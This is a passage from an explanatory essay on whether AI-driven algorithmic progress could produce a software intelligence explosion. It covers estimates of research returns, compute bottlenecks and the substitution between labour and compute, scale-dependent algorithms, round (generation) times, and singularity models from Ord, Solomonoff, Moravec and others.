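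However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose AI made engineers 1.3 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16. The average gain would still be 9% a point, but the gain over the last six points would be about 20% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A forecaster would therefore learn more from comparing two recent models than from comparing the newest model with one from early 2025.

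The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms have become 6 times as efficient each year while effort has tripled, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimated gain. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.9 for language models, it falls to 8%. But research effort may have grown faster recently, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold if progress stayed the same. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation gives little reason to think that the loop had already passed the threshold, but it doesn't show that the loop was well below it either.

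### What research budgets could reveal

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate how much research gains from more capable AI, using spending instead of surveys. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on each input brings the same gain. An input's share of the budget then measures how much research depends on it. If such a company spends 20% of its research budget on running AI models, 10% more AI labour adds about 2% to its research effort.

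To use this, a forecaster also needs to know how much AI labour a better model is worth. The available estimates imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. For one point to raise research effort by 15%, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI models if the 30% estimate is right, and all of it if the 15% estimate is right. No AI company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it one of the most useful figures they could release.

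The same estimates offer a rough check on Chan and colleagues' assumption that, under full automation, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by 1%. If AI labour were the only input to research, the estimates imply an increase of between 1% and 2%, so the assumption is at the bottom of the range. The check is weak because the estimates combine studies of different tasks and older models, and because AI researchers would still need computing for their experiments.

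### Acceleration in only some abilities

The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that contribute to the rest of the economy. AI might become much better at speeding up code or tuning a training run, where a program can check the result, while improving slowly at running a business or treating patients. Its algorithms could then improve faster and faster while most paid work doesn't accelerate similarly.

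Broad capabilities can accelerate too, but only if better algorithms keep improving them. That might not happen where progress depends on data that only real-world experience can provide. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example of a field where AI may have to wait for slow, noisy or expensive feedback. AI researchers can test many changes to their own software much more quickly.

Because of this distinction, AI research could be accelerating even if the economy is growing slowly, and rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency would not show that AI was about to transform other industries. AI research and the wider economy could also be linked in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn new skills from very few examples, which would help with almost any kind of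 work.

Even within AI research, an acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. AI halves the cost of the first process in a year, halves it again in the next four months, and again in the month after that. The total cost falls from $100 million to $75 million, $62.5 million and then $56.25 million. The annualized growth rate of overall efficiency rises from 33% to 73% and then to more than 250%. But the second process still costs $50 million, so further improvements to the first can raise overall efficiency by at most another 12.5%.

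Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone who measured efficiency during those 17 months would see a strong acceleration and might extrapolate it just before it ended. A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves reaches its own limit. For example, a kernel can't run faster than the chip's peak speed. To distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration, a forecaster would need to know which parts of AI development are improving and how much further each can improve.

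Some evidence suggests that today's AI agents use up the easy improvements quickly. METR had them try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Contributors to the project estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. If agents behave the same way inside AI companies, running more of them will bring smaller and smaller gains, although a more capable model may find improvements that its predecessor missed.

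### Why r could be higher than the estimates

Most estimates of *r* count only improvements in pretraining and leave out better post-training and scaffolds, which have also made models more useful. These estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips account for part of this drop. If software accounts for most of the rest, the AI workforce could grow faster than training efficiency suggests.

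More capable researchers may also contribute more than the equation allows. Chan and colleagues point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. The equation can't represent this difference because it treats better AI as more AI. But Ho and Whitfill add that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than effective compute. If *A* measured intelligence, the same research effort would have produced less progress, and *r* would be lower.

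Ideas that spread between fields and organizations also cause errors in measuring research effort. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique called residual connections that came largely from computer vision. A count of papers on language models leaves out the work that went into developing this technique. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the university research that OpenAI uses.

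Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If research effort across the whole field doubled each year while OpenAI's grew 3.2-fold, using the field-wide figure would raise *r* from 0.96 to about 1.6. OpenAI's figure could still be the better measure if few methods from universities work on the largest models.

### Why it could be lower

Economists have tested the equation mostly on economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster, and the equation can give absurd results when effort rises suddenly.

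Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI matches human experts, provided it costs no more to run than today's models. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, uncertain by about a factor of ten either way.

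Suppose such a workforce replaced 2,000 human researchers overnight. With a λ of 1.40, a 10,000-fold increase in effort would speed up progress about 400,000-fold, and software quality would double in half a minute. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting from today's pace, but nothing in the equation prevents it. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can contribute at any moment. This alternative removes the absurd result but is harder to fit to data.

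The estimates also come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips. Some of what looks like progress in algorithms may have depended on that growth. The Transformer, for example, helps models trained with a lot of compute much more than it helps others. If many improvements are like this, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than it was in the past.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling only algorithmic quality leaves capability at 100, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises capability to 400. A researcher who saw only that compute doubled and capability rose from 100 to 400 would credit better algorithms with half of the gain.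 The researcher would then wrongly expect better algorithms to keep raising capability after the supply of chips stopped growing.

However, this dependence may be weaker than past progress suggests. Companies that expected to have more chips every year had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale, and little reason to make better use of a fixed supply. Human or AI researchers who had to work with the same chips for years might search for different improvements, as university groups with small budgets already do.

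## Whether a fixed supply of chips would stop the acceleration

The main objection to the software feedback loop is that AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, as even university groups with small budgets do. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips, and progress might hardly speed up.

### Substitutes and complements

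The strength of this objection depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose testing any idea takes all of a company's chips for a week. The company can then test 52 ideas a year, whether ten researchers propose them or ten thousand. Economists would call the researchers and chips complements, because adding more of one helps little without more of the other. But if extra researchers could work out in advance which ideas would fail, the company could make the same progress with fewer tests, and labour would be a substitute for compute.

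In the standard formula, research effort is a kind of average of labour and compute. Suppose the two have equal weight and both start at 1, and labour then rises to 10 while compute stays at 1. If they are perfect substitutes, effort is the ordinary average, (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5. In the middle case (Cobb–Douglas), effort is the square root of 10 × 1, or 3.2. If they are strong complements, effort is 2/(1/10 + 1/1), or 1.8.

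| Labour, with compute fixed | Perfect substitutes | Middle case | Strong complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 500 | 32 | 2.0 |

With strong complements, effort never rises above 2, however many researchers the company adds. If doubling effort doubles the growth rate of software quality, and each doubling of quality halves that rate, the rate returns to its original level once quality has doubled.

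The measure of how easily one input replaces another is the elasticity of substitution. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, 1 in the middle case and 0.5 for the strong complements in the table. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what it means for the feedback loop:

- If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that *r*, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1.
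- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1. With equal weights, *r* has to exceed 2, which is more than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates (1.2 to 1.9).
- If it is below 1, extra AI labour can't cause an explosion unless improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case human researchers could have caused one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

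In the middle case, the result depends on the weights given to labour and compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights, the threshold for *r* is about 1.8, just below the highest of the central estimates.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how much research compute each company used per employee with how expensive employees were relative to compute. If companies switch heavily to compute as it gets cheaper, compute and employees are probably good substitutes.

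The paper's first model treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58. This means that if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. If compute and labour have equal weights, ten times the labour on a fixed supply of chips would multiply research effort by 4.6, which is close to the result for perfect substitutes.

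Their second model assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so it counts how many experiments of that size a company can run. If the company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, that number stays the same. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

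The two models disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first model, they were buying more of something that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace labour. In the second, they were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that labour couldn't easily replace it.

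Whitfill and Wu can't say which model is right. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The first model has better data, but its elasticity also fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

A gap in the data affects the second model more. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, although the second model is about the effect of that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's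 research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. A change in the true ratio over the decade could badly distort the result, though an error that was the same every year would not.

The analysis also uses just 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

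### Algorithms that improve with scale

A company with a fixed stock of chips also can't keep enlarging its training runs, and some algorithms help much more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much past algorithmic progress depended on training runs getting larger. It starts from an estimate that the algorithms for pretraining language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

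They first replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time. Most of the newer components saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this small size. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the combined gain was smaller because some of the improvements overlap.

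Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with size. The improvements to the Transformer since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the main design for language models before 2017, did grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

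Extending these trends to a large training run of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more as training runs grow. In a tiny run of 10^16 operations, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of only 20, which is less than Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

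Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention. Suppose the Transformer is 30 times as efficient as the LSTM in this year's training runs and 60 times as efficient in next year's larger ones. A researcher who uses the LSTM as the standard would report that algorithms had become twice as good in a year, although the only change was the addition of more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with the mixture of experts, a newer kind of Transformer that uses only part of its parameters for each token. As training runs get larger, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

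If training runs stopped growing, this kind of gain would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers might discover fewer good methods, because a method that works only at large scale can look useless in a small test. They conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The study's largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change it a lot. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. A company with a fixed supply of chips would still train at today's scale, so it would keep the gains it already has there and could test new methods at that scale.

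Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growth in training runs inflates estimates of *r* but argues that the effect is probably small. AI companies likely compare their new algorithms with their own from a few months or a year earlier, not with a design from before 2017, so their figures include the effect of only a short period of compute growth.

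Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 operations. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, so the new algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient at that fixed scale.

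A correction of this size could still turn a predicted acceleration into a slowdown. If research effort tripled over the same year, the correction would lower *r* from 1.1 to 0.83. But Davidson has also heard rumours that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year. Reducing that figure by the same proportion, to 7.5, would lower *r* only from 2.1 to 1.8, which still implies acceleration.

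### Getting more out of the same chips

Better researchers can learn more from each experiment. On TasteVal's small research tasks, the best human experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5. If AI researchers had the same advantage in company research, a fixed stock of chips would be as useful to them as 2.3 times as many chips would be to the best human experts. In the example with strong complements, ten times the labour would then multiply effort by 3.7 instead of 1.8.

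That would still be a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep getting better at using experiments as its numbers grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when it has to choose the goals.

Researchers can also run smaller experiments and extrapolate. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second model as a constant, which doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The outcome could change if AI kept improving extrapolation, so that researchers needed a thousandth of the compute one year and a ten-thousandth the next. Chan and colleagues think more research could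 plausibly improve extrapolation.

Developers have already predicted the loss of large models from much smaller ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Those forecasts were for a single training method, but a researcher has to find out which of several methods will be best at full size. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture of experts saves only a tenth of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at 10^20 might discard it. Tests at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 could show that the benefit was growing, and together they would use about a thousandth of the compute of the full run. Such tests would miss a benefit that appears only near full size.

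Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments that don't require the largest models. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can reproduce last year's best model with half the compute. But its new best model will use the same improvement, and an experiment at that scale will take as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that better algorithms don't increase the number of full-size experiments. Some research, such as the search for faster kernels, needs no training at all.

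A company could also move chips from other uses to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If research already gets two thirds of a company's chips, giving it the rest would increase research's supply by half, but only once, and would leave no chips for serving customers. AIs that do research also run on chips, so running more of them may leave less compute for their experiments.

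### Improving a model without retraining it

A better pretraining method makes the AI researchers more capable only after the company has used it to train a new model. With a fixed supply of chips, every large training run takes compute away from experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training would leave more compute for experiments.

The company could also improve the model it already has. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, reviewed ways to do this, including teaching a model to use tools, giving it a better scaffold and having it choose among several answers. The paper expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have improved a benchmark result by the same amount. For most of the methods, that increase was more than fivefold, while the extra training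 typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

At that rate, a company could try a hundred such improvements with the compute of one pretraining run. But the gains from different methods may overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and a model that scores higher on a benchmark because it can use a web browser might not be much better at AI research. Post-training also takes much more compute than it did in 2023, because companies now use large amounts of reinforcement learning.

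Reasoning models are the most important recent example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute. But these models use more compute to run. If a model needs ten times as many tokens for each task, a company with a fixed supply of chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

### Forecasts based on training compute

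On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

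This is some evidence that capabilities can rise quickly without enormous training runs, so the dependence on scale looks less serious. It is not conclusive, because training runs could have grown a great deal and still stayed below 10^26 operations. It is also not evidence that Anthropic could have made the same progress with a fixed supply of chips for research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

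In practice the supply of chips will probably keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. If labour and compute are strong complements, progress would then continue, but its speed would depend on how fast the company could add chips. If research compute tripled each year, research effort could grow no faster than about threefold a year in the long run, no matter how many AI researchers the company had.

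Better algorithms raise effective compute even when training runs don't grow, so a forecaster who looks only at training compute can miss most of the progress. McCandlish expects that capabilities could improve even faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. For the same reason, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the compute threshold for their rules from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

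Outside estimates of training compute have also typically been too high, according to Kaplan. Such errors affect estimates of algorithmic progress, because a model that reached the same score with less compute must have had better algorithms. Suppose a forecaster has the right compute figure for a model from two years ago but overestimates the newest model's compute by a factor of three. If the forecaster calculates that algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, they actually became 5.2 times as efficient. With research effort tripling each year, *r* would be 1.5 instead of 1.

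Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because it reflects the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan published Anthropic's a month later. A forecaster can extend these trends without knowing how much compute went into any model, but would still have to separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute to predict what would happen with a fixed supply of chips.

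### Experiments that could settle the question

To test directly how well labour and compute can replace each other, Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. Varying the amount of human labour would be expensive, so they suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

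The managers' answers might not be precise enough to show whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. As the table of substitutes and complements shows, doubling the researchers multiplies effort by 1.5 if the two are perfect substitutes and by 1.3 if they are strong complements. Few managers could judge such a small difference. Ten times the labour would multiply effort by 5.5 or 1.8, which would be much easier to tell apart. A company can't easily hire that many people for one team, but it can run ten times as many AI agents.

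A company could test whether experiments have to grow with the largest models by ranking many training methods in small runs and checking whether the ranking holds in larger ones. Davidson wants companies to train a model of last year's size with this year's algorithms and publish the gain, which would show how much of their progress needs no additional scale. Yearly records of the cost and size of experiments would replace the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

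Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their compute. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Repeated figures could show whether Anthropic gives AI systems more compute for research as they improve, but not how much progress that compute produces.

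A short randomised experiment could make compute look harder to replace than it would be over a longer period, because a team that loses most of its chips for only a month may wait to get them back.

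## How the time each round takes shapes the curve

The growth equation treats research as continuous, so whenever the software gets slightly better, the AI researchers working on it do too. In practice, they may have to wait months for the next training run before they improve. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one full round of this feedback loop takes. He shows that it largely determines whether self-improving AI could, even in theory, improve without limit by a fixed date.

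### Growth that reaches infinity

Ord starts from the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

where *A* is the AI's capability, *k* a constant and *p* a number that sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. (Ord writes *r* for this exponent. In the notation of the growth equation it is 1 + λ − β, so it exceeds 1 whenever λ/β does.) As in the equation that answered Yudkowsky's claim about smooth growth, an exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth and anything higher gives a finite-time singularity.

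If *k* is 1, *p* is 2 and *A* starts at 1, then *A* reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinity at time 1. A smaller exponent delays the singularity but doesn't remove it. Moravec (2003) worked out a formula in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that puts the singularity at time 10 if *p* is 1.1 and at time 100 if *p* is 1.01. Chan and colleagues' central estimates give a *p* of 1.39 and a singularity after about 19 months.

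In this equation, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. That is a peculiarity of the equation, as Ord shows with a different one:

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

If *A* starts at 2, it reaches 7 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4. Its percentage growth rate rises for ever, but *A* is finite at every date. When *p* is 2, successive doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. In the second equation they take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum eventually passes any number. If the logarithm is squared, they shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, and *A* reaches infinity at time 1.44.

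Growth like this could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of *A*, because they learn from one another. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reports that Ray Kurzweil defended a similar formula in a discussion with Moravec. Kurzweil argued that doubling the users of a network serves twice as many people but makes the network only slightly more valuable to each. Ord admits that the range of such equations is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it. The range is much wider when improvement comes in rounds.

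### Improvement in rounds

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the noise grows in steps, each lasting as long as sound takes to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, a step takes about a tenth of a second, so the noise seems to swell continuously. Steps that short hardly matter, but in AI development a step can last months.

Suppose an AI adds the square of its current capability in every round. Starting from 1, its capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If capability instead grows continuously, at a rate per round equal to its square, it reaches infinity at the end of the first round. With rounds of fixed length, capability never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum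 length.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions are both met:

- The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many of them fit into two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total passes any number of years.
- The gains add up without limit. They needn't grow. Adding one point in every round is enough.

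In Ord's analysis, larger gains per round can produce extremely fast growth, but they can't produce a singularity unless the rounds shorten quickly enough. This conflicts with the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI makes a bigger improvement than the last.

Doubling times don't show how long each round takes, because a doubling can get quicker while the rounds stay the same length. In the timetable based on Chan and colleagues' estimates, the last four of the nine doublings take 3.2 months in total, about as long as a single large training run. Either one new model would have to produce all four doublings at once, or the AI would have to improve without a new training run.

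If a company started a new run every week, a new model would arrive every week, but each would still be the work of AI researchers from three months earlier. Ord finds that a continuous equation with a fixed delay of this kind can't produce a singularity either.

### Solomonoff's example

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built one of the first mathematical models of this feedback loop. He assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years and that it would fall faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial scientists. If spending was high enough to match the human research community within a year at constant prices, the model reached infinity 4.6 years after computers could first do a computer scientist's job. This took 11 years with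 a tenth of the spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth.

Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead predicted a research community at least 100 times as large within the 11 years. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because that had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

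Ord presents a simpler version in which AI researchers get faster instead of more numerous. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The researchers run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite at year four. Yudkowsky's Moore's law example uses the same arithmetic but starts with 18 months. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff and quotes a version Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 with the same numbers as Ord's.

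Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because building or training the next system takes at least that long. The table compares the results with what human researchers would achieve if every round took two years.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | Speed with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
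| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | | 512 | 4 |
| 6 | | 8,192 | 8 |

The two versions are identical until three months before the supposed singularity. With the minimum round time, speed is 32 times its starting value at year four and then grows 16-fold a year.

Hanson attacked a different assumption. In an email to a futurist mailing list, Hanson (1996) asked why each doubling should take the researchers the same amount of thinking. If every doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, researchers who are twice as fast only keep pace, and speed still doubles every two years. If it takes 1.5 times as much, the rounds last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years and so on, and infinity moves from year four to year eight. Harder problems therefore have to cancel the whole gain in speed to prevent a singularity, whereas a minimum round time prevents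 it however easy the problems are. (Hanson's other objection was that faster computers are not the same as smarter ones.)

For software on a fixed stock of chips, the most obvious lower limit on the length of each round is the time needed to train a new model. Better algorithms can shorten it. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company with a 100-day run can keep the same length and get the benefit of four times the compute, or cut the run to 50 days and get the benefit of twice the compute. Davidson (2025), in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concludes that progress would still accelerate, but more slowly than without retraining. In his rough calculations, an initial training run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all but extreme cases.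 With an initial run of 30 days, it takes about twice as long and usually more than seven months.

Ord accepts that companies could make their rounds much shorter, but he doubts they could bring them near zero, because he expects the gains from very short loops, such as scaffold redesign, to run out quickly.

### Why a short record cannot settle the outcome

Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the equation with a fixed exponent, a growth rate that rises with capability is a sign of a coming singularity. But at least three futures are compatible with these data:

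- Growth stays at 30% a month because the rounds have reached their minimum length. Capability after a year is 18 times its starting value.
- Growth keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability after a year is 310 times its starting value and after two years 81 million times, but it never becomes infinite.
- Capability doubles in the fourth month, doubles again in the following two weeks, then in one week, and so on. It becomes infinite at the end of the fifth month.

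The opposite mistake is possible too, as an older model by Moravec illustrates. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that human researchers alone would make computers exponentially faster, and that computers also contribute to the research in proportion to their speed. If human researchers alone would double the speed every two years, his equation gives these figures:

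| Years before infinity | Computers' contribution, relative to people's | Growth in computer speed over the previous two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 2.03 times |
| 8 | 7% | 2.07 times |
| 6 | 14% | 2.14 times |
| 4 | 33% | 2.33 times |
| 2 | 100% | 3 times |

Six years before the singularity, growth is still so close to an ordinary doubling that few real measurements would show the difference. A better early sign is the computers' share of the work, which roughly doubles every two years from the start.

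Moravec thought his assumption about how knowledge speeds up computers was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. His model still produced a singularity when he weakened the assumption considerably, and even when computing power grew only with the square of knowledge, but not when the two grew in proportion. This sensitivity is a problem for forecasters, because no existing measure of capability is precise enough to determine which side of such a threshold AI research is on.

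Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from growth over a limited period without strong assumptions about the equation. An estimate that *r* exceeds 1 is evidence of acceleration over the measured range, but λ and β could change as the software improves. He recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a company's rounds had shortened from a year to three months and then stopped shortening, a forecaster would have a reason to expect steady exponential growth, possibly before it was clear from capability scores alone.

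Several researchers fitted world population with a hyperbola, a singular curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The curve matched the data well, but Sandberg reports that population has not followed it since about 1970. He still defends such models, because a model can describe growth well for a long time before a factor it leaves out becomes dominant. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinite values in some conditions, and physicists treat these as limits of the theory but still use it elsewhere.

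### Four phases and several ceilings

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at a much higher rate.
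4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Growth in the third phase is exponential only if each round improves capability by the same percentage. If each round instead adds the same number of points, growth is linear.

In the example with a three-month minimum, the second phase lasts less than four years. If growth didn't slow down, the AI would reach a ceiling of a million times the starting speed before the end of year eight. A ceiling a thousand times higher would add only two and a half years. Raising the ceiling therefore makes the final system far more capable without delaying the end of progress by much.

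Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games from a bad enough starting position, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Energy and materials set a lower limit, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms.

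Progress could also stop much earlier for lack of data. An AI may be unable to learn skills that people rarely write down, or skills for which no program can grade its attempts. Ord objects to discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end only in perfect rationality. If the first limit an AI reaches depends on its design or its data, two explosions could end at very different levels. Chalmers accepts that physical laws rule out infinite speed and intelligence, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence could still rise far beyond human levels.

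### Does it matter whether the curve has a singularity?

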